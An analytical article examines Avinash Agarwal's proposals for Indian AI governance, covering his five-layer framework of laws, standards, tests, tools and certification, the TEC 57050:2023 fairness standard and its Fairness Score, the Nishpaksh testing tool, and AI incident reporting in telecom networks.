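# Avinash Agarwal's case for standards and certification in India's AI governance

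## Agarwal's argument: from legal principles to certificates

Avinash Agarwal is an Indian telecommunications official who writes about how governments can check whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems follow the principles that governments publish. The European Union has put some AI principles into law, UNESCO and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) have issued recommendations, and India has had a national AI strategy since 2018. Nearly all of these texts call for fairness. Agarwal argues that a word like "fair" has little effect on a working system until somebody has written down what the system must do, how to test it, which figure to report and who signs the result. He proposes using technical standards and certificates for this, and takes many of his examples from India.

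Agarwal belongs to the 1992 intake of the Indian Telecom Service, a government service. In January 2023 he was a deputy director general at the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), which writes telecom standards for India's Department of Telecommunications (DoT). *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, 2025) still gave TEC as his address, but he has since moved to the DoT itself. A biography from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, also lists two posts in its study groups and a doctorate in progress on trustworthy AI at the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology in Pune. Manisha Nene, his co-author on the governance papers, works at the same institute.

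Agarwal and Nene (2026) state in a footnote to *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* that their views are personal. This matters because Agarwal often writes about standards and tools from his own department, and a reader could easily mistake his proposals for official plans.

### Standards, tests and certificates

Suppose a bank buys software that recommends which loan applications to approve. A standard is a published technical document that states requirements or test methods. A standard for this software might require the approval rates of men and women to stay within a set margin of each other. An assessment procedure is the method for testing that requirement, including which applications to run through the software, how many, and how to calculate the gap. A certificate is a formal statement that the software meets the standard.

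In self-certification, the developer tests and certifies its own system. In a third-party audit, a body independent of both the developer and the user tests it. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, allow for both, but they do not think self-certification can ensure accountability without outside oversight. They observe that developers who run fairness tests in-house generally don't issue a certificate. They also include continuous monitoring, because a system can stop complying after it passes.

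Standards are voluntary, but they can become binding if a law cites them, a buyer writes them into a tender, or a regulator adds them to an approval that suppliers already need. In their telecom paper, Agarwal and Nene propose the third route. They would add checks for fairness, robustness and AI security risks to India's Mandatory Testing and Certification of Telecom Equipment (MTCTE), a compulsory regime that deals mainly with electromagnetic interference and compatibility, safety and conventional security. Suppliers of AI-based network equipment would then have to meet a fairness standard that had been voluntary.

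### The five layers

The 2025 framework arranges these instruments in five layers, from the general to the specific. Governments and multilateral organisations are responsible for the first layer, the laws, regulations and policies that set a goal, for instance that AI must not discriminate. Standards organisations such as ISO and IEEE are responsible for the next two. They turn the goal into requirements in the second layer and attach a test method to each requirement in the third. The fourth layer holds the software that runs the tests and the metrics that express the outcome. Universities, researchers and industry are responsible for this layer, and they supply measured results that are comparable across systems. Developers and auditors are responsible for the fifth layer, where they use these results to decide on certification.

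Agarwal and Nene trace the requirement "be fair" through all five, once for the world and once for India:

| Layer | Worldwide | India |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Laws, regulations and policies | EU AI Act; OECD principles | National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence |
| 2. Standards | ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report on bias | TEC fairness standard |
| 3. Assessment procedures | IEEE P3198 and the ITU's E.AIQ, both drafts | TEC fairness standard |
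| 4. Tools and metrics | AI Fairness 360, What-if, Fairlearn, Aequitas; demographic parity, equal opportunity | Nishpaksh (in development in 2025); Fairness Score, Bias Index |
| 5. Certification | IEEE CertifAIEd; self-certification | "evolving" |

India has no AI-specific law, so the requirement starts out as policy. The national strategy and the responsible-AI papers that followed it ask for unbiased algorithms in general terms. TEC's 2023 standard makes this more specific for systems that learn from labelled examples in tables of data, such as loan records. It also supplies checklists, step-by-step methods and a report template. Academics are building a software tool, Nishpaksh, with TEC and with funding from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). The tool is meant to carry out the assessment and compute the Fairness Score, a single figure that Agarwal devised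 with two co-authors. When the framework appeared, people in India were still only discussing certificates based on the standard, and there were proposals for voluntary fairness labs at leading academic institutions, which have fewer corporate conflicts of interest than a commercial auditor might.

In the Indian column, the division of labour looks thinner than the scheme suggests. TEC wrote the standard and the procedure and is helping to build the tool, which computes a metric that came from one of TEC's own officials. This overlap may be unavoidable in a young field, but it falls short of having a different body responsible for each of the five layers. The last row of the worldwide column is also weak, because Agarwal and Nene describe CertifAIEd in one passage as a scheme that certifies individuals and in a later one as a scheme that evaluates AI systems. If the first description is right,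 the row contains only self-certification, which they consider insufficient.

Another difficulty is who decides what "fair" means. Demographic parity holds when the loan software approves men and women at the same rate. Equal opportunity holds when, among applicants who would repay, it approves men and women at the same rate. Software can pass one test and fail the other, and a law that only prohibits discrimination does not specify which test to use. In the five-layer scheme, that choice falls to the standards writers or, further down, to the researchers and companies who own the metrics. Agarwal and Nene want civil society to help write the standards, which partly addresses the problem, but they do not give it a comparable place in the fourth layer.

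### What the argument rests on

The framework rests on three premises, and the evidence for them is uneven. One is that laws set goals without specifying test methods, which seems right, at least for the texts Agarwal and Nene examine. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess them for bias, but on their reading it does not specify methods or benchmarks, so two assessors could reach different verdicts on the same system.

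Another reason is that buyers cannot test systems for themselves. Testing often requires writing code, and Agarwal and Nene point out that not every organisation has the expertise or the money. This is plausible for a small clinic but less so for a national telecom operator with its own data scientists, though even the operator may not have access to a vendor's training data.

The premise that comparable results build trust appeared earlier, in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* by Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022). They expected a common process to reduce ambiguity and allow comparison, and a third-party certificate to make organisations more confident in the systems they intend to deploy. To support the proposal, they trained a model repeatedly on biased and unbiased data from several datasets and checked that the score detected the bias. This tested the score, but not whether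 buyers trust certified systems more. Nor did it test whether that trust would be justified, since a certificate based on a poor test could raise confidence as much as one based on a good test.

### Who oversees it and who pays

Agarwal and Nene reject the idea of putting a national AI regulator at the head of this scheme, which they say could be "impractical and counterproductive", because responsibilities diverge between principles and certificates. A hospital and a phone network can share a principle of fairness, but they need different tests and certificates, and each typically has a regulator already. Agarwal and Nene therefore prefer many actors who cooperate and share infrastructure.

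The reasoning is good for the lower layers, where sector knowledge matters most, but weaker as a case against any central body. Agarwal and Nene call coordination between the layers essential, yet they name nobody to provide it. If the health and telecom regulators set different thresholds for the same chatbot, it is unclear who would settle the matter. Agarwal is willing to concentrate authority within a single sector. The telecom paper would give one existing body, such as TEC or the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), charge of AI incident reports and the power to penalise companies that fail to file them. TRAI has since taken the sector route independently, with a draft AI framework for operators in October 2026, according to Business Standard's *Trai proposes AI governance framework, accountability rules for telcos* (2026).

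Agarwal and Nene concede that detailed standards and certification can disproportionately burden small and medium firms, which may lack the staff and money to comply. They propose public support through subsidised certification, training, simpler tools for firms with few resources, and shared audit bodies or regional certification hubs. They give no figures, so it is unclear how large the subsidy would have to be. Nishpaksh, a publicly funded testing tool, is the only concrete example. The authors doubt that such a tool would be commercially viable, given how many open-source ones exist, and they credit MeitY's funding with making it possible. A publicly funded tool should make tests cheaper to run, but firms would still have to pay for the auditor and for repairs to any system that fails.

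### What the "validation" can establish

Agarwal and Nene say that two case studies validate their framework. They chose fairness and AI incident reporting for contrast, because fairness has attracted a great deal of law and research while incident reporting has attracted little. For each field, they listed the instruments they could find at each of the five layers. Fairness had instruments at nearly every layer but a gap at certification. Incident reporting had gaps at all five, from patchy legal duties at the top to no certification scheme at the bottom.

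This exercise is useful because a ministry could fill in the same table to see what India still lacks, and the missing auditors are a real finding. But "validation" is too strong a word for it. The authors chose the fields, drew up the rows and filled them in, and one of the two fields includes Agarwal's own metrics. It is hard to see what result could have counted against the framework, since a full row would show that it maps existing practice and an empty row that it uncovers gaps. An empty row is also a gap only to someone who already agrees that the instrument belongs there, so the finding that nobody certifies companies' incident reporting will not persuade a reader who doubts that certifying it would do any good.

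For policy, the important claim is that certified systems do less harm, which a map of instruments cannot show. Showing it would require comparing outcomes for loan applicants under certified and uncertified software, or at least checking whether two auditors agree about the same system. Agarwal and Nene report no study of either kind.

### Other countries, and the ITU draft

In their 2026 paper, Agarwal and Nene extend the argument beyond India. They note that most countries have no horizontal AI law, meaning one law that covers AI in all sectors, and say these countries can add AI duties to their existing sector rules. They offer India's telecom sector as a "replicable blueprint" for regulators in Asia, Africa and Latin America. They name Australia, Nigeria and Singapore among the countries in a similar position, and leave a detailed comparison of those countries' laws to future research.

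That omission is serious, because the Indian route depends on more than the lack of a horizontal law. India also has a recent telecommunications act with room for new rules, a standards body inside the responsible department and compulsory equipment testing. A comparison would have to establish whether Nigeria has equivalents. India may also not remain without a horizontal law. The authors saw "no clear roadmap" to one, but in October 2026 the government promised a consultation paper on regulating AI within a month, as reported in The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

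In April 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI text systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Infocomm Media Development Authority proposed International standard on quality assessment* (2026). The proposal fits Agarwal's general view that governance needs common test methods. It also suggests that Singapore, a country on his list, may prefer to write standards rather than import India's.

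Indian officials promote the approach to other countries. Lokmat Times reported that a DoT official praised TEC's fairness ratings at a New Delhi workshop, held jointly with the ITU, for countries around the Bay of Bengal. IANS's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026) reports that the communications minister cited TEC's AI standards at another joint event, where India appeared as one of ten pilot countries in an ITU programme and offered to lead technical cooperation across the Global South. Neither report mentions a foreign government that has adopted the ratings or standards.

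A better test of uptake is E.AIQ, a draft ITU standard for judging the quality of conversational AI such as customer-service chatbots. Agarwal and Nene report that it lists the Fairness Score and the Bias Index, from which the score is computed, as fairness metrics. They place the draft in the ITU's Study Group 11, but the work programme entry, ITU's *Framework for quality evaluation of conversational AI (C-AI) system* (2020), lists it under Study Group 12, which deals with service quality. The entry lists India and the company Orange as supporters. The public summary mentions performance indicators and an "Artificial Intelligence Quotient" but not fairness. The ITU restricts the full text to registered users, so the public cannot check whether the current version still contains Agarwal's metrics.

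The draft has moved slowly. The ITU registered the project in September 2020, and India submitted a full text in January 2025. The Technical University of Berlin filed comments in August 2025, so at least one foreign institution has engaged with it. But the next version, *Evolved baseline text ITU-T E.AIQ* (2026), came from Agarwal's own department, India's Department of Telecommunications, in May 2026. The study group met in Geneva the following month, and ITU's *Executive Summary, SG12, June 2026* (2026) lists the 15 standards the group put forward for approval. E.AIQ is not among them. So far, the draft is evidence that India is pressing for such a standard at the ITU, but only weak evidence that anyone else wants Agarwal's metrics. The group next meets from 19 to 27 January 2027, so the official target of 2026 looks unlikely to be met.

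## The fairness score and India's fairness standard

A certificate needs a figure to report, and Agarwal proposed one before he and Nene drew up the five-layer framework. In January 2022, Agarwal and colleagues combined several existing measures of discrimination into a Bias Index for each protected attribute (a characteristic, such as gender or race, on which a system should not discriminate) and a Fairness Score for the whole system. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre included both in its 2023 fairness standard.

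### The five metrics

For each attribute, the method divides people into a privileged group and an unprivileged group. Two of its five metrics describe the training data, and the other three describe the trained model's decisions on data held back for testing.

The right-hand column below gives the values for marital status in UCI Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census. The model predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. High income is the favourable outcome, and married people are the privileged group.

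| Metric | What it compares | Ideal | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | Rate of favourable outcomes in the training data, unprivileged minus privileged | 0 | −0.3831 |
| Disparate impact | The same two rates, unprivileged divided by privileged | 1 | 0.1429 |
| Equal opportunity difference | Among people whose true outcome is favourable, the gap in how often the model predicts it | 0 | 0.4123 |
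| Equal mis-opportunity difference | Among people whose true outcome is unfavourable, the gap in how often the model wrongly predicts a favourable one | 0 | 0.2509 |
| Average odds difference | The average of the previous two gaps, with the sign reversed | 0 | −0.3316 |

The five overlap considerably. The first two use the same pair of rates, which readers can work out from the table. About 45% of married people in the data earned over $50,000, compared with about 6% of unmarried people. The fifth adds no information to the third and fourth, and it can be small when those two gaps point in opposite directions.

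The first two also differ from demographic parity in the earlier loan example because here they concern past outcomes, before any model has made a decision, rather than the software's own approvals. The other three treat the recorded outcome as the truth. That is reasonable if the record shows whether a borrower repaid, but much less so if it shows whether a manager chose to hire somebody, because a model that perfectly copies a prejudiced manager has no error gap.

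### The formulas

The Bias Index is the root mean square distance of the metrics from their ideal values:

Bias Index = √[ sum of (metric − ideal)² ÷ number of metrics ]

For marital status, the squared distances add up to about 1.224. Dividing by five and taking the square root gives 0.4948. The Fairness Score then treats the indexes in the same way and subtracts the result from 1:

Fairness Score = 1 − √[ sum of (Bias Index)² ÷ number of protected attributes ]

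The original UCI Adult data has indexes of 0.1864 for race, 0.3114 for gender and 0.4948 for marital status. Their root mean square is 0.3543, so the Fairness Score is 0.6457. An ideal system has indexes of 0 and a score of 1.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend a tolerance band of ±10% around the ideal, so an index up to 0.1 counts as unbiased and a score of 0.9 or more counts as fair. They cite the US four-fifths rule for employee selection, under which a group suffers adverse impact if its selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. That rule implies a 20% tolerance, and they do not derive their stricter figure from it. They would let the band vary with the use case but say it should ideally stay fixed for benchmarking.

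### The procedure and the experiment

The proposed certification procedure has twelve steps. The auditor identifies the protected attributes, decides which group is privileged on each, and sets the tolerance band. The next steps are to calculate the two training-data metrics, train the system, run it on test data, and calculate the three outcome metrics. The auditor then plots all five metrics against the band, calculates the indexes and the score, and decides whether to grant the certificate. The last two steps cover developers who withhold their training data and the need to recertify systems that keep learning in use.

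To try this out, the authors used three public datasets: UCI Adult, German Credit (good and bad credit risks) and a health insurer's records of which customers wanted vehicle insurance. They made seven scenarios from these, rebalancing some of the data by adding and removing records until both groups had the same rate of favourable outcomes. In each scenario they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on 85% of the records and tested it on the rest.

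The last column below is a new calculation from their published metrics. It leaves out the two training-data metrics, as an auditor would have to if the developer withheld the data.

| Scenario | Published score | Outcome metrics only |
|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult, original | 0.6457 | 0.794 |
| UCI Adult, gender balanced | 0.7025 | 0.796 |
| UCI Adult, race balanced | 0.6508 | 0.758 |
| UCI Adult, marital status balanced | 0.8909 | 0.932 |
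| German Credit, original | 0.8963 | 0.896 |
| German Credit, sex balanced | 0.9136 | 0.888 |
| Health insurance, original | 0.8878 | 0.991 |

The published scores do reflect the large differences. UCI Adult scores poorly, as expected from earlier research on the dataset, and its score rises most when the authors balance marital status, the attribute with the highest index. Only one of the seven scenarios reaches 0.9.

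Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the score correctly judges fairness in these cases. The insurance result contradicts this, since they find no significant gender bias in that data, yet its score is below their own pass mark. The low score comes almost entirely from disparate impact, which is 0.7519. The published metrics imply that about 13.8% of men and 10.4% of women had the favourable outcome. The gap is only 3.4 percentage points, but the women's rate is three-quarters of the men's, which would also fail the four-fifths rule. When favourable outcomes are rare, a small difference can produce a low ratio, and the Bias Index averages differences and ratios as if they were on the same scale. Alternatively, the ratio may be right and the authors may have dismissed a real disparity.

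### What an average can conceal

The sex-balanced German Credit model passes with a fairness score of 0.9136 even though its equal mis-opportunity difference is 0.167, outside the ±0.10 band. This means that among bad credit risks, the model wrongly predicts good credit more often for one sex than the other.

A system can also pass overall while failing on one attribute. Suppose loan software approves 90% of the men who would repay and 56% of the women who would, with no other disparity. Its Bias Index for gender is 0.17. If the indices for race and marital status are both 0, the Fairness Score is 0.902 and the system passes. (This calculation is not from the paper.) Adding an attribute with no measured bias therefore raises the score, which gives developers a reason to include more such attributes.

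Rebalancing the training data has a similar effect, because it sets the two training-data metrics to their ideal values regardless of the model's decisions. For German Credit, the published score rose from 0.8963 to 0.9136 after balancing, while the score on outcomes alone fell slightly, from 0.896 to 0.888. Balancing race in UCI Adult cut the published race index from 0.186 to 0.049, but on outcome metrics alone the index rose from 0.029 to 0.063. A better published score is therefore not always evidence of a fairer model, although balancing gender and marital status did improve the model's decisions on those attributes.

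Withheld data is probably the larger problem in practice. For the original UCI Adult model, leaving out the training-data metrics raises the score from 0.646 to about 0.794 without any change to the model. Across the seven scenarios, the omission reverses three verdicts. The insurance model and the UCI model with balanced marital status would pass, and the sex-balanced German Credit model would fail. These figures suggest that two scores are comparable only if they use the same metrics, and arguably the same attributes, although Agarwal and colleagues say that assessors may use different metrics for different systems and still compare the scores.

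Agarwal and his coauthors anticipated some of these problems. Their procedure has the auditor check each metric against the band, which would expose both the 0.167 in the German case and the gap in the loan example. If the developer withholds the training data, the certificate has to state that nobody checked statistical parity and disparate impact, and the test data should be close to unbiased on every protected attribute. The UCI recalculation above uses the paper's ordinary test data, so it shows the effect of dropping those metrics without also requiring near-unbiased test data. They also suggest that the law could require developers to share training data in some cases, and recommend periodic recertification.

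These are sensible precautions, and the check on each metric is the most useful. But the authors never say that a metric outside the band must block a certificate. The auditor decides "based on the above observations", so it is unclear whether the German case would be certified. A simple fix would be to require a pass on every index, and perhaps every metric, as well as on the overall score.

Other weaknesses come from the two-group design. Agarwal and colleagues ask who should choose the protected attributes, and concede that somebody could manipulate the choice of privileged group to get a favourable result. They test each attribute separately because testing combinations is difficult, so software could treat both women and non-white people fairly on average while treating non-white women badly. The paper also gives no margins of error, which matters when a score of 0.8963 fails and 0.9136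 passes.

### From the paper to TEC 57050:2023

TEC invited suggestions on procedures for "Voluntary Fairness Assessment" in a letter of 22 February 2022, about a month after the date on the paper, according to Indian Bureaucracy's *TEC initiates fairness assessment of AI/ Machine Learning Systems*. A draft standard followed on 29 December 2022, and nasscom (2023), the Indian technology industry's association, sent comments on it. The final text, TEC 57050:2023, *Fairness Assessment and Rating of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, was released on 7 July 2023, according to OpenGov Asia. OpenGov Asia's *India Advancing Responsible AI* reports that the standard's policy basis is the responsible-AI principles of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, specifically equality, inclusivity and non-discrimination.

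The standard has three steps, which Agarwal and colleagues described in their 2025 paper on extending it. First, the assessor uses a detailed questionnaire about possible sources of bias in the data, the model and the setting where people will use it, and rates the risk as high, medium or low. The rating helps determine how much test data is needed, how varied the data must be and how much risk is acceptable. Next, the assessor picks metrics that suit the use, such as statistical parity difference or equal opportunity difference, and sets a threshold for each. Finally, the assessor tests the system under various scenarios and compares outcomes across attributes such as race, gender and age, before and after deployment.

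The Bias Index and the Fairness Score come directly from the 2022 paper. The risk questionnaire is new, because the earlier procedure left the width of the band to judgement and gave no method for choosing it. The standard covers interfaces, pipelines and infrastructure as well as data and models, and it distinguishes bias already in the data from bias introduced by design choices and bias that emerges when a system enters a new setting. A score therefore means less without its context. A hospital and a recruiter that choose different metrics and thresholds may both report 0.92, but the recalculations above show that the two figures may have little in common.

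The standard, TEC 57050:2023, is voluntary. Agarwal and colleagues present it as more specific than the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which covers many AI risks at a high level. That seems fair, but the standard is also narrower. Although it mentions text, images, audio and video, its assessment centres on labelled tables of data (supervised learning), so it suits a loan-approval model but not a customer-service chatbot.

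### Proposals for images, text and generative AI

In the 2025 paper, Agarwal and colleagues propose to close that gap with methods from existing research. For images, they want assessors to look for groups that are missing or over-represented, camera angles and lighting that vary with the group, and loaded or vague labels. One method converts visual attributes into a table so that ordinary statistics apply. Another trains a classifier to identify which dataset an image came from. If it succeeds, the datasets differ in ways that a model might learn. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, can show whether a model relies on irrelevant features.

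Their example of a vague label is "non-white", which can hide diversity within a group. The 2022 experiment used nearly the same category when it divided race into "White" and "Other than White".

Several of the tests for text examine word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. The Word Embedding Association Test measures, for instance, whether "engineer" lies closer to male words than to female ones, and a later version does the same with whole sentences. Another kind of test swaps "he" and "she" throughout the test data and checks whether the model performs equally well on both versions.

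The authors would adapt these tests for large language models and add two more kinds. Probability-based tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences that differ only in the group they mention. Generation-based tests give the model prompts and examine its replies, sometimes using a second model to classify them for sentiment or toxicity. The authors cite research in which ChatGPT wrote letters of recommendation that associated leadership more strongly with men than with women.

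This is a good survey of techniques, but it is still some way from a standard. The paper sets no thresholds, reports no trials, and does not explain how the results would enter the Bias Index, which needs an ideal value for each metric and a common scale. The obvious ideal for a gap in loan approvals is zero, but for a chatbot that discusses nursing, someone would have to decide whether the ideal is equal association with men and women or agreement with the actual workforce. Access is another obstacle, because an outside auditor who can only read a commercial model's replies cannot inspect its embeddings.

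### Nishpaksh

Even for tabular data, assessors had no software that followed the Indian standard. *Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) presents an open-source tool meant to fill that gap. The government funded the tool through MeitY's IndiaAI initiative. Agarwal's two co-authors work at IIIT Delhi.

Nishpaksh is a web dashboard that takes the user through the three steps. The questionnaire covers seven areas, from data to human oversight, and rates each on a five-point scale. The user then specifies the type of model and the task, and chooses metrics and thresholds for the sector. Before calculating the metrics, the software looks for proxies, which are features that seem harmless but stand in for a protected attribute. It resamples the data repeatedly to give 95% confidence intervals, which the 2022 experiment lacked. Finally, it produces a report in TEC's template, suitable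 for self-certification or an outside auditor.

Prakash and colleagues argue that foreign tools do not account for Indian conditions, where caste, region and economic background can act as proxies for bias. They tested their own tool on COMPAS, an American dataset about reoffending, with race and sex as the protected attributes, so the experiment provides no evidence about caste or region.

They trained three logistic regression models (a simple statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes). One was a "fair" baseline with a constraint meant to equalise outcomes between groups, and the other two used race-related or gender-related features without the constraint. The published results do not support their reading of the experiment:

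| Metric (ideal 0) | "Fair" baseline | Race-bias model | Gender-bias model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 0.187 | 0.106 | −0.287 |
| Normalised disparate impact | 0.753 | 0.368 | −0.699 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.226 | 0.094 | −0.368 |
| Average odds difference | 0.176 | 0.074 | −0.273 |
| Equalised odds | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.273 |

Prakash and colleagues write that the baseline comes closest to parity, but it is further from parity than the race-bias model on every metric. The two columns may be swapped, or the constraint may not have worked. The last row also conflicts with their definition, which adds the two error gaps together. By that definition, the baseline value should be about 0.352, not 0.176.

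A change to the Bias Index makes this more serious. The 2022 formula measures distance from ideal values, whereas Prakash and colleagues measure distance from the baseline model, which gives the baseline a perfect index of 0 by definition. Under the 2022 formula, the five published metrics give the baseline an index of about 0.378 and the race-bias model about 0.182 (both new calculations). An auditor using the new formula could therefore certify a biased system because it resembles a biased reference. Prakash and colleagues do not print a Bias Index or a Fairness Score for any of the three models, so it is unclear which formula the software applies. Running the 2022 datasets through the tool would be an easy way to check, and the question needs to be settled before anyone relies on the tool's reports.

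### Certificates and the robustness standard

There is no public evidence that any AI system holds a certificate under TEC 57050:2023. In 2025 certification was still under discussion, and the Nishpaksh paper names no certified product and no company that has used the tool on a live system. The proposed voluntary assessment labs at universities could supply assessors, but they would need some independence from the tool's builders. A university that both wrote the software and carried out the assessments would have little incentive to publicise faults in either.

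TEC has also planned a companion standard on robustness, which broadly means whether a system keeps working properly when its inputs or conditions change. BharatNet's *DoT Says, India Leading the Way in Drafting Global Standards* reports that Niraj Verma, a senior DoT official, told a roundtable on AI standards that TEC was developing it. *MeitY and DoT working on projects for fair AI development* reports that TEC set a deadline of 15 December 2024 for comments on voluntary standards for rating robustness in telecom networks and digital infrastructure. It also reports that the two departments signed agreements with IIIT Delhi, Amrita University and a defence institute.

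There is no sign of a finished robustness standard since then. In April 2026, a notice in the Gazette of India (2026) formally notified two TEC standards under the Telecommunications Act, one for microducts (the narrow tubes that carry fibre-optic cable) and one for a database of AI incidents. The notice does not include the fairness standard or a robustness standard, though a robustness standard could have been published elsewhere.

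## Reporting AI failures in telecom networks

The incident-database standard in that notice is part of a separate line of Agarwal's work. A certificate can cover only what someone has tested, and Agarwal and Nene want telecom operators to report the failures that tests miss.

Their main example is beamforming, a 5G technique that concentrates a radio signal on a user's phone instead of spreading it evenly. Suppose engineers train an AI model to choose the beams for a square area, but most of their data comes from users along a single diagonal path. If they test the model on data from the same path, it appears to work perfectly. After launch, people elsewhere in the square get a worse connection, even though there has been no attack on the network or leak of personal data.

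The example comes from the O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that works on radio networks. The equipment maker Ericsson has described a similar risk: if operators have historically invested more in some regions, a model trained on their data may work well only there. The people who lose out often live in rural or poorer areas. Both sources describe possible faults rather than faults observed in a live network.

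### What counts as an incident

Agarwal and Nene define a telecommunications AI incident as an event or malfunction, involving AI systems in telecom networks or services, that leads directly or indirectly to any of four outcomes:

- disruption, degradation or manipulation of telecom functions
- unauthorised access to network resources or data, or their alteration or misuse
- bias, vulnerabilities or unpredictable outcomes in automated processes
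- harm to people, property or the environment

Intent does not matter. The beam model qualifies twice, because it degrades service and because it is biased.

The authors sort incidents into three classes. Cybersecurity incidents include attacks that use crafted inputs to evade an AI intrusion detector. Data protection incidents include a chatbot disclosing a customer's private information. The third class covers all other failures and includes most of the authors' examples: the beam model, maintenance software that misses failing hardware, and a scheduler that reboots equipment at peak hours. One of the cybersecurity examples fits the definition badly, because criminals who use generative AI to write phishing messages to telecom staff are running their own AI, not a system in the operator's network.

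The EU AI Act sets a much higher threshold. It requires reports of "serious incidents", which for infrastructure means a "serious and irreversible disruption" of its management or operation. The beam model's failure would probably not qualify, since the network still works and engineers can retrain the model on better data. The Act also counts breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Agarwal and Nene quote this clause but do not apply it to their examples of discriminatory service. It might apply if the badly served areas were mainly home to an ethnic minority, but poor coverage alone would not be enough. They make the same complaint about the OECD's definition with less reason, because the wording they quote mentions disruption of critical infrastructure without requiring it to be serious or irreversible.

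### Indian law and the beam model

Agarwal and Nene examine three areas of Indian law: cybersecurity, telecoms and data protection. None clearly requires an operator to report the beam model.

CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, receives incident reports under rules from 2013. The authors accept that the rules define a cyber incident broadly enough to include a complete network outage caused by AI. But the incidents that organisations must report include items such as probing of critical systems and unauthorised access, and a slow connection that still works is hard to classify as any of them. The definition also covers events that undermine public confidence, which might worry an operator's lawyer, but this does not create a clear duty to report slow connections.

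The Telecommunications Act 2023 lets the government make cybersecurity rules, but it does not define a reportable incident or mention AI. Two sets of rules from 2024, on telecom cyber security and on critical telecom infrastructure, give companies six hours to report a security incident. The cyber security rules define a security incident as "an event having real or potential risk on telecom cyber security". The beam model creates no such risk, so the six-hour deadline does not apply.

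The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 requires reports when something compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of personal data. Even if the beam model uses customers' locations, serving those customers badly does not expose or corrupt their data.

This reading of the three areas is convincing, but it leaves out an obvious candidate, the quality-of-service standards that TRAI sets for operators. Persistently slow service looks more like a quality problem than a security problem. The authors argue that ordinary service agreements suit AI poorly because AI can spread a small flaw quickly, its decisions are hard to explain and its behaviour can drift. That is a good reason for a regulator to want to know the cause of bad service, but it doesn't show that the existing quality standards would miss the bad service itself. They might if operators report averages over large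 areas, and checking this would have strengthened the case.

Other countries have the same gap. Agarwal, Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *AI Regulation in Telecommunications*, compared ten countries and found that telecom regulations took little account of AI, while most frameworks still focused on conventional cybersecurity and data protection.

The Indian analysis describes the law as it stood in 2025, when the data protection rules were still a draft, so later amendments could change the details. The April 2026 notice in the Gazette of India creates no duty to report anything, so it did not close the gap. TRAI's October 2026 draft would have operators report serious AI failures, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* notes that the draft does not yet specify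 deadlines.

### A common record

Reports are easier to compare if they share a format. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) proposed a fixed list of fields for each record (a schema) and a fixed set of categories for classifying the incident (a taxonomy). They had presented both at a conference in 2024.

They started from two public databases. In September 2024 the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 759 incidents, and the AIAAIC Repository held 1,009 incidents and 411 broader issues. AIID has no field for location or sector, and AIAAIC has none for a summary or the affected parties. Neither records severity, cause or software version. Of the 26 public fields in the proposed schema, AIID covers seven and AIAAIC covers 18, but they share only five (identifier, title, date, deployer and developer), so merging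 them would leave many entries blank.

The definitions are harder to fix, because adding columns does not change them. AIAAIC includes smog from gas turbines at a data centre of the AI company xAI, which Agarwal and Nene do not consider an AI incident. AIAAIC may well have included it deliberately, since its full name refers to "Controversies" as well as incidents. A merged total would still mix failures of AI systems with objections to the AI industry.

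Even a perfect merger of the databases would reveal little about telecoms. AIID and AIAAIC rely on open submissions, and the OECD's monitor collects news stories, so all three tend to miss faults inside a company's network. Agarwal and Nene add that reports come disproportionately from a few individuals and Western newspapers, with little from countries such as India.

The proposed schema has 30 fields. Most describe the event, its severity and cause, the AI application, and eight kinds of harm, from physical injury to violations of human rights. One links to a fuller account, and the last four hold the submitter's details, which the public does not see. The taxonomy classifies incidents by type, affected system, severity, cause and harm.

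The record below illustrates how the main schema fields and the taxonomy apply to the beam model. The operator, vendor, software name, place and dates are invented.

| Field or category | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Beam-selection model gives poor service away from main road |
| Summary | Training data came mostly from users on one road; speeds were lower elsewhere |
| Date | 3 March to 20 August 2026 |
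| Location | Eastern district of City X |
| Affected parties | Subscribers who live or work away from the road |
| Sector | Telecommunications |
| Issue | Unequal quality of service |
| Application and version | BeamSelect 2.1 |
| Technology and purpose | Machine learning; choosing 5G beams |
| Deployer and developer | Operator A; Vendor B |
| Transparency | Customers did not know that AI chose the beams |
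| Incident type | Service quality degradation |
| Affected system | Edge/access network |
| Severity | Moderate (partial service degradation) |
| Cause | Human-related AI error |
| Harm | Economic: lost business for some shops; no other known harm |

The cause is the least satisfactory entry because the taxonomy offers only misconfiguration, maintenance errors, security vulnerabilities and human-related errors. It has no category for skewed training data or model drift, which are the main concern of the 2026 paper, so a researcher could count those failures only by reading each summary. The date is also awkward to record, since the schema has a field for the exact date and this fault began unnoticed on the day of the launch.

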